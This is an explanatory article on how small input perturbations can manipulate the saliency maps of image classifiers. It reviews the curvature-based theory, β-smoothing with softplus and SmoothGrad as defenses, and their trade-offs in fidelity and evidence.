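# Curvature reduction and gradient smoothing as defenses for saliency maps

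## Why a small input change can rewrite a saliency map

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an input a neural network's prediction is most sensitive to. The network is usually an image classifier, which scores an image for each class it has learned, such as cat or dog, and predicts the class with the highest score. The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how fast that score would rise or fall if the pixel were slightly brighter. A doctor might use the map to check whether a network that labels a tissue sample malignant responded to the suspicious part of the sample or to something else.

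An input x is a list of d numbers, and g(x) is the score of the winning class. The saliency map is the gradient h(x) = ∇g(x), the list of the d partial derivatives of g. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so practitioners commonly add the absolute values of the three derivatives to get one value per pixel.

Someone who knows the network can completely change the saliency map without changing the prediction, by altering the image so slightly that a viewer will hardly notice. One family of remedies reduces the curvature of g. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. The argument for both relies on a curvature-based explanation of the problem that researchers developed between 2017 and 2020.

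### Gradients in ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, most often ReLU, max(0, x), which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU unit is therefore either off or on. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input and its gradient is constant. The input space is divided into regions where this holds, each with its own gradient, and the saliency map jumps when the input crosses from one region into another.

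Several other explanation methods build on the gradient or replace it, and the same experiments often cover them:

- Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel, which for a linear model gives that pixel's exact contribution to the score.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image (all zeros, say) to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
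- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative components to zero at each activation.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a relevance of one at the winning output and hands it back layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed.

### The map attack

A map attack uses optimization to find a small input change that alters the saliency map but not the prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) formulates this as maximizing the difference between the old and new maps while keeping the predicted label the same and changing no pixel value by more than a bound ε. The paper tests three attacks. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as possible. The third attack concentrates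 the scores in a region chosen beforehand, and in one example it shifted them from a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

They ran the top-k and mass-center attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using a small pre-trained network called SqueezeNet. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence hardly moved. As a baseline, they also shifted every pixel up or down by ε at random. With ε = 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255), this noise alone left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after, whether the maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a descendant of LRP. The optimized attacks changed the maps far more than the noise did.

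Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to disturb the map or drag it somewhere. Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can dictate it pixel by pixel. Their attacker picks a target map h_t, which may have nothing to do with the image, and looks for a manipulated image x_adv that meets three conditions: its map is close to h_t, the network's output is nearly the same as before, and the change x_adv − x is too small to see. The search runs by gradient descent on the loss

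‖h(x_adv) − h_t‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

where g stands for the whole list of class outputs and the number γ sets how much weight the unchanged output gets against the matched map. After every step the procedure clips the pixel values back into the valid range. The loss contains no term for the size of the change, so the smallness of the change is a finding of the experiment. Holding the entire output fixed is also a stricter demand than keeping the label, because a user who watches the confidence values would notice nothing either.

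The main experiment used ImageNet and VGG-16, a pre-trained network. The team manipulated 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods: the plain gradient, the four listed above, and Pattern Attribution, which reweights the backward pass with learned patterns. Each target map came from a second random image. In one example, a picture of a dog got the explanation of a cat. In another, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". All classifications stayed the same, and the median change in the output, ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖, was on the order of 10⁻³ for every method.

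The evidence is broadest for VGG-16. For three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), the similarity figures cover the gradient method, and for the smaller CIFAR-10 image collection, the supplement reports only LRP. The attack also requires access to the network's internals because it differentiates through the network. Within those limits, nothing has overturned the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected the heat maps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, while the predictions stayed the same.

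### Two units are enough

All inputs with the same score form a surface in input space, and the gradient stands at right angles to that surface. An attacker who keeps the output fixed moves along it. Where the surface is flat the perpendicular keeps its direction, and where it bends sharply the perpendicular swings round within a short distance. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLU units:

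g(x) = relu(w1·x) + relu(w2·x), with w1 = (1, 1)/√2 and w2 = (1, −1)/√2

Take the input (0.005, −0.015). Here w1·x is negative, so the unit with weights w1 is off, and the map is w2. Now walk to (0.005, 0.015) without ever changing the output. The route has three straight stretches:

| From | To | Units on | Output | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.005, −0.015) | (0.01, −0.01) | w2 | 0.0141 | w2 = (0.71, −0.71) |
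| (0.01, −0.01) | (0.01, 0.01) | both | 0.0141 | w1 + w2 = (1.41, 0) |
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.005, 0.015) | w1 | 0.0141 | w1 = (0.71, 0.71) |

The start and end points are 0.03 apart, and the map turns by 90 degrees between them. Dividing all coordinates by a thousand makes the walk a thousand times shorter but leaves the three maps unchanged. The output also shrinks, but it stays constant along the walk. So no fixed number limits how much the map can change per unit of distance. Displaying absolute values would hide the sign flip between w2 and w1, but it would still show the second input's score dropping to zero in the middle stretch.

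### The path-length inequality

For functions without kinks, the Hessian H limits how much a small input change can alter the map. H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of g with respect to the input. A tiny change δ in the input changes the map by roughly Hδ, as Ghorbani and colleagues had already noted. In a purely linear model, H is zero and the map is the same at every input, so an attacker can't alter it by changing the input.

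A larger change is a sum of tiny ones. Let γ(t) now denote a path that leads from x to x_adv as t runs from 0 to 1, with velocity γ′(t). Adding up the changes along the way gives

h(x_adv) − h(x) = ∫ H(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and the length of Hγ′ is at most the norm of H times the length of γ′. If H* is the largest norm the Hessian reaches on the path, and L the length of the path, then

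‖h(x_adv) − h(x)‖ ≤ ∫ ‖H(γ(t))‖ ‖γ′(t)‖ dt ≤ H* · L

The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The inequality also holds, more tightly, with the largest absolute eigenvalue, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm. If H* bounds the Hessian everywhere, the path can be a straight line, and L is then the size of the input change. The 2019 paper had a narrower version that applies to movement along a surface of exactly constant output.

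The attacker chooses the size of the input change, up to the point where people would notice it. Defenses in this family therefore lower H*, for example by replacing ReLU with the smoother softplus function or by adding a Hessian penalty to the training loss. A small H* rules out large changes to the map, but an attacker may or may not be able to find one when H* is large.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of images to their large number of inputs. They consider a single unit S = q(w·x), where q is a curved function, and shift every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The relative change of the scores is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, times q″/q′. If the squared weights sum to one, the sum of the absolute weights can be as large as √d for an image with d pixels, so many imperceptible shifts can add up to a considerable effect. This explains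 the size of the effect but not why the map's pattern changes, since in this model every pixel's score changes by the same factor and a normalized map would stay the same. Changing the pattern requires at least two units, as in the example above.

### Zero curvature almost everywhere

The saliency map of a ReLU network can change even though the network's Hessian is zero at almost every input. The Hessian is zero there because the slope of max(0, x) is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist. Setting H* = 0 in the inequality on this basis would wrongly imply that the map cannot change.

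The mistake is to leave the kinks out of the integral, because all of the change in a ReLU network happens there. In the 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues correct the formula by writing the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an idealized spike that is zero except at one point and has an integral of one. On the walk in the table, switching on the unit w1 then contributes +w1 and switching off the unit w2 contributes −w2. The total is w1 − w2, the difference between the last map and the first. Softplus spreads each spike into a bump of finite height, which makes the ordinary inequality usable again.

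The vanishing Hessian doesn't stop an attacker either, although it makes the search harder. Gradient descent on a map needs the map's derivative, which in a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere and so gives no direction to follow. Both attack papers replace ReLU with softplus during the search, then test the finished image on the original ReLU network, where the attack still works. For most methods, the 2019 team raised the softplus parameter β from 10 to 100 during the search so that the softplus network increasingly resembled the original.

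### Measuring how far a map has moved

Let u be the map before the change and v the map after it, each with n entries. The studies use these measures:

- Pearson correlation (PCC) is Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) divided by √Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · √Σ(vᵢ − v̄)², where ū and v̄ are the mean values. It equals 1 when the maps are identical up to scale and shift, and 0 when they have no linear relation.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares means, variances and covariance inside small windows (7 × 7 pixels in the 2020 paper) and averages over the windows; 1 means identical.
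- Mean squared error (MSE) is Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²/n. It depends on the scale of the maps, so one normalizes them first.
- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored pixels that the two maps have in common.
- Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the pixels' ranks instead of their scores.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between u and v.
- Center shift is the distance that the map's center of gravity travels.

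These measures can disagree badly about the same pair of maps. Ghorbani and colleagues reported that random noise destroyed most of the top-1,000 overlap without substantially changing the maps' overall shape, and that center shift agreed best with human perception among the measures they compared. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism in *Rethinking Robustness* that top-k overlap and rank correlation may penalize a map unfairly. A low overlap score alone is therefore weak evidence that a viewer would draw a different conclusion. The choice of maps to compare also matters. After a targeted attack, a good defense keeps the map similar to the original and unlike the attacker's target, but a map that has become noise meets only the second condition.

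### Noise, carried-over attacks and direct attacks

Papers on defenses report "robustness" under perturbations of very different strength. A random-noise test adds noise weak enough to leave the output roughly unchanged, then compares the maps. The 2020 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues are random-noise tests, even though the paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". Such noise can change an undefended map substantially. On their plain ReLU network for CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range lowered the average PCC to 0.32. If the noise is too strong, however, it can change the predicted class, and a different map is then to be expected. In an example given by Kiourti and colleagues, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the class of about half the noisy copies.

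A defended map that is stable under random noise may still be vulnerable to an attack. Noise with independent entries of standard deviation σ has length about σ√d, where d is the number of inputs, and to first order it typically changes the map by σ‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. An attacker can take a step of the same length along the direction of strongest curvature and change the map by σ√d times the largest eigenvalue of H. If nearly all the curvature lies in one direction, the attack changes the map about √d times as much as the noise does, which is a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, with their 3,072 inputs. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point in general terms: in a high-dimensional input space, random sampling may easily miss the damaging examples.

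In a carried-over attack, someone optimizes the image against the plain, undefended map and then computes the defended map on that image. The attacker either does not know about the defense or ignores it. An attacker might have reason to ignore it, because attacking a plain gradient takes much less computing than attacking an average over many gradients. Wang and colleagues optimized images against the saliency map of ResNet-50, a larger network, and examined how other maps of the same 200 images changed. The Integrated Gradients maps changed markedly, and the SmoothGrad maps changed less. But an image built to exploit one set of kinks may lose its effect simply because the defense has moved them.

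A direct attack puts the defended map itself into the loss. It is the hardest of these tests because, with an equal budget, a perfect direct attacker could always use the best noise or the best carried-over image. A real attacker's search can get stuck or rely on a poor stand-in for the defended map, and then a failed attack is weak evidence that the defense works. Only an upper bound such as H* · L covers untried attacks, and for a deep network that bound may be far too loose to be useful in practice.

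### What a remedy can cost

A map that ignored its input would pass every one of these stability tests, so any gain in stability has to be considered alongside the effects on accuracy, computing time, and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Extra computing time may be needed during training or for each explanation (a plain gradient map takes a single forward and backward pass). Fidelity is whether the map still describes the behavior of the model it is meant to explain.

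Fidelity is the hardest property to define. A common definition, which Kiourti and colleagues restate, uses many sets of pixels of equal size. For each set, it compares the sum of the map's scores with the drop in the model's output when a neutral baseline value replaces those pixels. Fidelity is the correlation between these two quantities across the sets. This tests large changes to the input, whereas a gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal ones, so even an untouched saliency map may have low fidelity.

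The main drawback of a remedy depends on whether it changes the explanation or the model. Remedies that change only the explanation leave the network and its accuracy intact, but the map then comes from a smoothed version of the network and may not be faithful to the original. Remedies that retrain the model produce a map from the new model's true gradient, but they may reduce accuracy and lengthen training, and the map does not explain the old model's decisions.

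Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the saliency map correctly reflects the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that it is the network that is fragile. Kiourti and colleagues go further and object that the usual robustness tests measure the network, though they are presented as tests of the explanation method. They would compare maps only between inputs to which the model gives nearly the same score. Their objection is strong against noise tests and attacks that preserve only the label, but much weaker against the 2019 attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which replaced the map while holding the whole output nearly constant.

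## Replacing ReLU with softplus only when the explanation is computed

The cheapest remedy in this family leaves the trained network alone and computes the map on a modified copy. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed it in 2019, in the same paper as their pixel-by-pixel attack, and called it β-smoothing. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the original network and note the predicted class.
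2. Copy the network with all its weights, and replace every ReLU in the copy with softplus at a small β. The team found that a value around one works well.
3. Run the image through the copy and take the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input.
4. Show this gradient as the map, next to the original network's prediction.

The swap requires no retraining, and accuracy doesn't change because the original network still makes the predictions. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass through the softplus copy, while SmoothGrad needs both passes for each noisy image, typically 10 to 50 images. The swap also works for the other five explanation methods in the 2019 experiments, with their usual rules applied to the copy.

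### How softplus changes the two-unit network

Softplus with parameter β is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)). Its first two derivatives are

slope: 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

second derivative: β / (e^(βx/2) + e^(−βx/2))²

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1. The second derivative is largest at x = 0, where the denominator is 4, so its maximum is β/4. This is 25 for β = 100 and 0.2 for β = 0.8. Because the slope always rises by 1 in total, a lower peak in the second derivative must be wider. The slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of about 4.4/β, which is 0.044 for β = 100 and 5.5 for β = 0.8.

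The network with two ReLU units from the previous section shows what this does to a map. There, a walk between two points 0.03 apart turned the map by 90 degrees at constant output. Swapping the activation gives these values at the two ends of the walk:

| Activation | Map at (0.005, −0.015) | Map at (0.005, 0.015) | Output at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.014 |
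| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.014 |
| Softplus, β = 0.8 | (0.708, −0.003) | (0.708, 0.003) | 1.74 |

With β = 0.8, the map turns by only half a degree. But it now gives the second input a score of almost zero, although the ReLU network is equally sensitive to the first and second inputs. The output is also more than a hundred times too large.

The example is extreme because its units receive sums of about 0.01, which are tiny compared with 1/β. How much a given β smooths depends on the size of these sums. If they were a hundred times larger, β = 0.8 would smooth them only as much as β = 80 does now, so a β around one won't suit every network. The 2019 team met this problem when they attacked DenseNet-121. They started their search at β = 10 for the other networks but had to start at 30 for DenseNet, because at smaller values the softplus map no longer resembled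 the ReLU map.

### Principal curvatures

Dombrowski and colleagues justify a small β through the geometry of the surfaces on which the output is constant. For an image with d inputs such a surface has d − 1 dimensions. They divide the gradient by its length,

n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

which keeps the relative scores of the pixels and leaves an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface, the unit normal.

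When you take a small step along the surface, the rate at which the normal tips per unit of distance depends on the step's direction. On a cylinder of radius R, the normal tips at a rate of 1/R for a step around the cylinder and 0 for a step parallel to the axis. These rates are the cylinder's principal curvatures. A surface with d − 1 dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures at every point, one for each of d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions. The normal never tips faster than |λmax|, where λmax is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value. For a CIFAR-10 image, the surface has 3,071 principal curvatures at that point, and a single large one may be enough for an attacker.

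### The 2019 theorem and its proof

Let g be a network with softplus units, p an image, and S the surface of all inputs with the same output as p. Consider the part of S inside a small ball around p. The theorem assumes that this part is in one piece and that the length of the gradient never drops below some c > 0 on it. For any other image p₀ in this part,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

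Here λmax is the largest principal curvature anywhere in the part, and C is a positive constant that depends on the weights. The geodesic distance d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images. The proof has four steps.

**Bound the Hessian.** Differentiating the network twice with the chain rule gives a sum of terms. Each term contains a second derivative of softplus from one layer m, and otherwise only weights and slopes. The slopes are at most 1, and the second derivative is at most proportional to β. With W(l) for the weight matrix of layer l out of L, and Frobenius norms throughout, this gives ‖H‖ ≤ βC̃, where

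C̃ = Σₘ ‖W(L)‖ ⋯ ‖W(m+1)‖ · ‖W(m)‖² ⋯ ‖W(1)‖²

The weights of layers 1 to m appear twice because they propagate the change in the input forward to the unit whose slope changes, and the gradient from that unit back to the input.

The derivative of n along the surface has two terms, H/‖∇g‖ and a multiple of the gradient. The second term drops out because the gradient is perpendicular to every direction along the surface. Restricted to those directions, H/‖∇g‖ is therefore, up to sign, the matrix that describes how the surface bends.

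The eigenvalues of this matrix are the principal curvatures. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is at least |λmax|. With the bound on H and the lower bound c on the gradient norm, this gives |λmax| ≤ βC̃/c, so C = C̃/c.

Along each short stretch of a path on the surface, n changes by at most |λmax| times the length of the stretch. Summing over the stretches shows that n changes by at most |λmax| times the length of the whole path, so the shortest path gives the tightest bound.

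The 2019 proof uses the bound β where β/4 would suffice. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues use β/4 in a more general version of the proof's first step, which makes the bound on the Hessian four times smaller.

### How much the bound guarantees

Two unit vectors can differ by at most 2, so the theorem adds no constraint once βC · d(p, p₀) reaches 2. In a deep network, this happens at very small distances. For example, if a network has three layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 10, then C̃ is 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶, or 1.11 million. With β = 0.8 and c = 1, the theorem adds no constraint for images more than about two millionths apart along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues don't compute C for VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights. VGG-16 also contains max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, and replacing ReLU with softplus doesn't remove the kinks in these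 layers.

The floor c is a property of the softplus copy, so it can change with β. Where the gradient is nearly zero, a small change can swing its direction, and if c shrinks as fast as β, the bound doesn't improve. The paper's statement that smaller β values "provably result in increased robustness" is therefore true of the upper limit at a fixed c, but the map itself might not move less. C̃, though, is the same for every β because the swap keeps the weights. It would vary across networks trained with softplus from the start, since each would have its own weights.

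Geodesic distance can also be much greater than the straight-line distance between two images. In the two-unit network the difference is slight, since the distance is 0.034 along the ReLU surface and 0.03 in a straight line. But if a surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images can sit on opposite sides of the fold, far apart along the surface. The theorem then allows their maps to be completely different.

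The theorem also covers only movement along a surface where the softplus copy's output is constant. Users see the original network's output, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will keep that output constant instead, which means moving along a different surface. The path-length inequality of the previous section, which also holds along a straight line, avoids both problems. The first step of the theorem's proof gives H* = βC̃ for this inequality, so the copy's plain gradient (not divided by its length) can change by at most βC̃ times the size of the input change. C̃ is no smaller here, so this limit is probably just as loose for deep networks.

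In the published version of the paper, Dombrowski and colleagues explain why they look at surfaces of constant output. Earlier proposals had limited how fast the map may change under any small perturbation. They object that when a small perturbation changes the output drastically, the map should change too, since it should explain the change in output. This is a good argument for the theorem, but it applies less well to β-smoothing. A smaller β lowers the limit on the whole Hessian, so it also restrains the map's response to perturbations that change the output.

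### Undoing an attack on the unsmoothed map

Because the bound is so loose, support for β-smoothing comes mainly from two experiments, both using VGG-16 and ImageNet photographs. In one, the team tested whether an attack carried over to the smoothed maps by computing them for images that had been manipulated to change the unsmoothed map.

Dombrowski and colleagues gradually lowered β and measured how closely the manipulated image's map correlated with the attacker's target and with the original map. As β decreased, the correlation with the target fell and the correlation with the original rose. They plot these curves for the gradient and LRP, show example maps at β = 5 and β = 0.8, and report that lowering β works for all six explanation methods. Increasing SmoothGrad's noise had the same effect.

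The attacker's search also runs on a softplus network, and for most methods β rises from 10 to 100 during the search. A defender who smooths with a β in that range computes roughly the map that the attacker optimized. To protect the map, the defender needs a β well below that range, about one for VGG-16.

The result is no evidence about an attacker who prepares for the defense.

### Direct attacks on the smoothed map

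In the other experiment, the team fixed β at 0.8 and ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed map. The smoothed copy of the network has a second derivative everywhere except at the pooling kinks, so the attacks could differentiate the map itself instead of a stand-in. A failed attack is therefore better evidence that the defense works than it would be for a defense that only hides its gradient.

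Attacks on the smoothed maps came less close to their targets than attacks on the plain maps. For all six methods, the mean squared error between the attacked map and the target was higher, and the structural similarity and Pearson correlation were lower. Dombrowski and colleagues also plot the correlations image by image for the gradient method, and the attacked plain maps clearly match the target better than the smoothed ones. When attacked directly, SmoothGrad resisted about as well as β-smoothing.

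The attacker also had to alter the images as much as before or slightly more. In the supplement's plots, the Pearson correlation between original and manipulated images stays roughly between 0.99 and 1 for both kinds of map, so the changes remained small. The paper gives these results as plots without averages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The settings in the supplement weaken the comparison, because most attacks on smoothed maps had a smaller budget. The learning rate in this table scales the size of each step:

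| Explanation method | Attack on the plain map | Attack on the smoothed map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,500 steps, rate 0.001 | 500 steps, rate 0.00025 |
| Gradient×Input | 1,500 steps, rate 0.001 | 500 steps, rate 0.00025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 500 steps, rate 0.005 | 200 steps, rate 0.0025 |
| LRP | 1,500 steps, rate 0.0002 | 1,500 steps, rate 0.0002 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1,500 steps, rate 0.001 | 500 steps, rate 0.0005 |
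| Pattern Attribution | 1,500 steps, rate 0.002 | 500 steps, rate 0.0005 |

For the plain gradient, the attack on the smoothed map used a third as many steps and a quarter of the learning rate. The supplement doesn't explain the difference, though the search may have converged sooner because the function was smoother. The published paper reports a few hundred steps for attacks on plain maps, while the preprint reports a few thousand, so the final step counts may have been closer. In the table, only LRP had the same attack settings for plain and smoothed maps. It also became harder to manipulate when smoothed, which is the clearest evidence that the defense withstands a direct attack.

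The direct attacks also don't show whether the smoothed maps stayed close to the originals, because the team reported only the distance from the target. A map could have missed the target and still moved far from where it started.

### The map of a different function

Softplus is always larger than ReLU, by (1/β) log(1 + e^(−β|x|)), where x is the unit's summed input. The gap is widest at x = 0, where it equals log(2)/β, which is 0.007 for β = 100 and 0.87 for β = 0.8. It shrinks as x moves away from zero, and at β = 0.8 it is less than 0.01 when x is 6.25 or −6.25.

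For the same input, each softplus unit in the copy outputs slightly more than the ReLU it replaces. The next layer multiplies these excesses by its weights, some positive and some negative, and adds them up, and then its own softplus units add new excesses. Over many layers the errors may largely cancel or may accumulate, and the construction guarantees neither. The smoothed map is the exact gradient of the softplus copy, not of the ReLU network that made the prediction.

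As β approaches zero in a network made only of weights and softplus units, the slope of every unit approaches a constant, so the saliency map depends only on the weights and becomes the same for every image. Manipulating an image then can't change the map, but the map also can't explain the network's output for that image.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published reviews with the paper, and one reviewer asked how a map from a network with different activations could still explain the original network. The reviewer suggested comparing the two maps on unattacked images.

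The preprint's supplement includes a comparison of this kind for gradient maps, with β from 1 to 1,000. The maps agree well when β is large. The Pearson correlation scale runs from 1 down to 0.2, which suggests that the maps lose much of their pixel-by-pixel agreement at the β values near 1 that the defense uses. In the example pictures, the gradient maps become less noisy as β falls, and Dombrowski and colleagues say they start to resemble the maps of LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Pattern Attribution.

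This resemblance is hard to interpret. It may mean that smoothing removes noise and reveals the pattern that more elaborate methods also show. But a clean map is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that some explanation methods produce visually appealing maps that are insensitive to the model.

### Pixel flipping

A low correlation with the plain gradient would matter less if the smoothed map described the original network better than the plain gradient does. Pixel flipping is one way to test this. It sets an image's pixels to zero one at a time, starting with those scored highest in the map, and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls. A faster fall means the map gives high scores to pixels that matter more to the network's predictions.

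The same reviewer had asked for such a test, and Dombrowski and colleagues added it to the published version, using the complete ImageNet validation set. The β-smoothed gradient performed better than the plain gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad. In their reply to the reviewers, the team acknowledged that with β far below one, the map is more robust but performs badly on this test. They considered β ≈ 1 the value at which both robustness and performance improve.

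This is evidence that the smoothed ranking carries information about the original network, but it covers only the order of the pixels and large changes to the image. Accuracy may fall partly because photographs with many blacked-out pixels look unlike the network's training images, so other researchers retrain the network on the altered images before measuring the drop.

### Predicting the original network nearby

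A later experiment in *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) tests smaller changes to the image. It measures how well a gradient predicts the original ReLU network's output in a ball around the image x₀. For random points in the ball, the prediction is the network's true output f(x₀) plus the gradient times the displacement from x₀. The mean squared error between the predicted and actual outputs is low when the gradient describes the neighborhood well.

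The softplus gradient had a much smaller error than the network's own gradient. For the class score of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 0.30 to 0.013 in a ball of radius 0.25, and from 5.0 to 0.52 at radius 1. On MNIST, it fell by a factor of about 900 at the smaller radius and 170 at the larger one. Torop and colleagues also used each gradient to choose the direction that should lower the predicted class's probability most, then moved each image a fixed distance in that direction. After a step of length 1 on CIFAR-10, the original network kept its prediction for 21.5% of the images with the plain gradient, 8.5% with the softplus gradient, and 96.5% with random directions.

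The gradient of the softplus copy can describe the original ReLU network's behavior across a neighborhood of an input better than the ReLU network's own gradient does. The ReLU gradient is exact within the linear region containing the input, but that region may be far smaller than the neighborhood.

The result doesn't justify using β = 0.8, though. The team tried more than 100 values of β on separate validation images and chose the one that predicted most accurately, without considering resistance to attacks. They also used the original network's output as the starting point, which removes the copy's offset from the comparison. A value of β that predicts well may be too large to stop an attacker, and none of these studies measured both prediction accuracy and resistance to attacks on the same maps.

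Torop and colleagues also criticize softplus for smoothing each unit separately, because β then has no clear meaning as a distance in the input space. They demonstrate this with a two-input network trained to reproduce a function in which the strength of the interaction between the inputs differs by quadrant (5, 3, 12 and −10). At the origin, an average that weights the quadrants equally should give 2.5. Averaging over Gaussian noise gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest, while the softplus copy of the network almost never did, whatever the value of β. This test concerns second derivatives. For the gradient alone, softplus and SmoothGrad often tied in the prediction experiments, so the uneven smoothing may do less harm to saliency maps.

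Other researchers expect smoothing in general to reduce fidelity somewhat. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model yields robust explanations without losing fidelity. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines an "explanation gap" to measure how much smoothing through a substitute model distorts the explanation.

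### Whether the copy still makes the same predictions

One could check the copy by measuring its accuracy or how often it predicts the same class as the original. Dombrowski and colleagues report neither figure for the swapped VGG-16. β-smoothing doesn't need the copy's predictions. But if the copy gives a dog photograph its highest score for "cat", the gradient for "dog" comes from a network that classifies the photograph differently from the original, and the user has no way of noticing. A user who takes the class from the copy's prediction would get a map for the wrong class.

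*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) takes the agreement for granted. It uses the same swap to measure how pairs of inputs act together, which requires second derivatives, and these are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. It justifies this by stating that the 2019 paper proved that the swap changes a trained network's outputs and maps only minimally.

Neither of that paper's two theorems shows this. The curvature theorem compares two images within one softplus network, and the other links softplus to noise averaging for a network with a single unit. The copy does approach the original as β grows. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the smoothing with β = 10, where softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.07 per unit. Their assumption is therefore more plausible there than at β = 0.8, where the difference can be twelve times as large.

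*H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of pixels that jointly influence a classifier, smooths ReLU with a different function because that function gave less noisy explanations than softplus. Each substitute produces a different copy of the network, with its own errors. For a given network and β, running a set of test images through both the original and the copy would show how often their predictions differ, and would take one extra forward pass per image.

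## SmoothGrad and the averaging of gradients over noisy inputs

β-smoothing changes the network's activations and then takes a single gradient. SmoothGrad keeps the network as it is and perturbs the image many times. To explain a prediction for an image x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and computes the gradient of the predicted class's score at the noisy image. It repeats this n times with fresh noise and averages the results:

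ĥ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇g(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* to clean up the gradient maps of image classifiers, which look noisy because high scores are scattered over pixels that seem random to a viewer. They conceded that those pixels might matter to the network, but conjectured that the derivative fluctuates so sharply at small scales that its value at a single point means little. To illustrate this, they moved an image along a short line towards a copy that a viewer can't tell from the original. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly.

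Smilkov et al. compared saliency maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledged that the effect might have another cause, such as noise acting differently on different textures. They didn't test SmoothGrad against attacks on saliency maps, but such attacks exploit the gradient fluctuations they describe.

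### The gradient of a blurred network

With infinitely many samples, SmoothGrad's average becomes an expected value. Let g_σ(x) be the network's score averaged over all noisy versions of x:

g_σ(x) = E[g(x + ε)] = ∫ g(x + ε) q(ε) dε

where q is the density of the noise. Because q is symmetric, this is the convolution of g with q, the operation that blurs a photograph, applied here to a function of d inputs. The noise doesn't depend on x, so the derivative can move inside the integral:

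∇g_σ(x) = E[∇g(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right side of the identity. The identity holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks, because a noisy image lands exactly on a kink with probability zero. Wang and colleagues use the identity to treat SmoothGrad on a network of any depth as the saliency map of a different model.

SmoothGrad, like β-smoothing, estimates the exact gradient of a substitute function. Unlike replacing ReLU with softplus, its blur also removes the kinks in max-pooling layers. Its noise scale σ is a distance in the input space, unlike β. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the ReLU map turned by 90 degrees between two inputs 0.03 apart. With σ = 0.1, the expected SmoothGrad map turns by about 9 degrees between the same inputs, from (0.727, −0.060) to (0.727, 0.060).

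### One unit: noise turns ReLU into softplus

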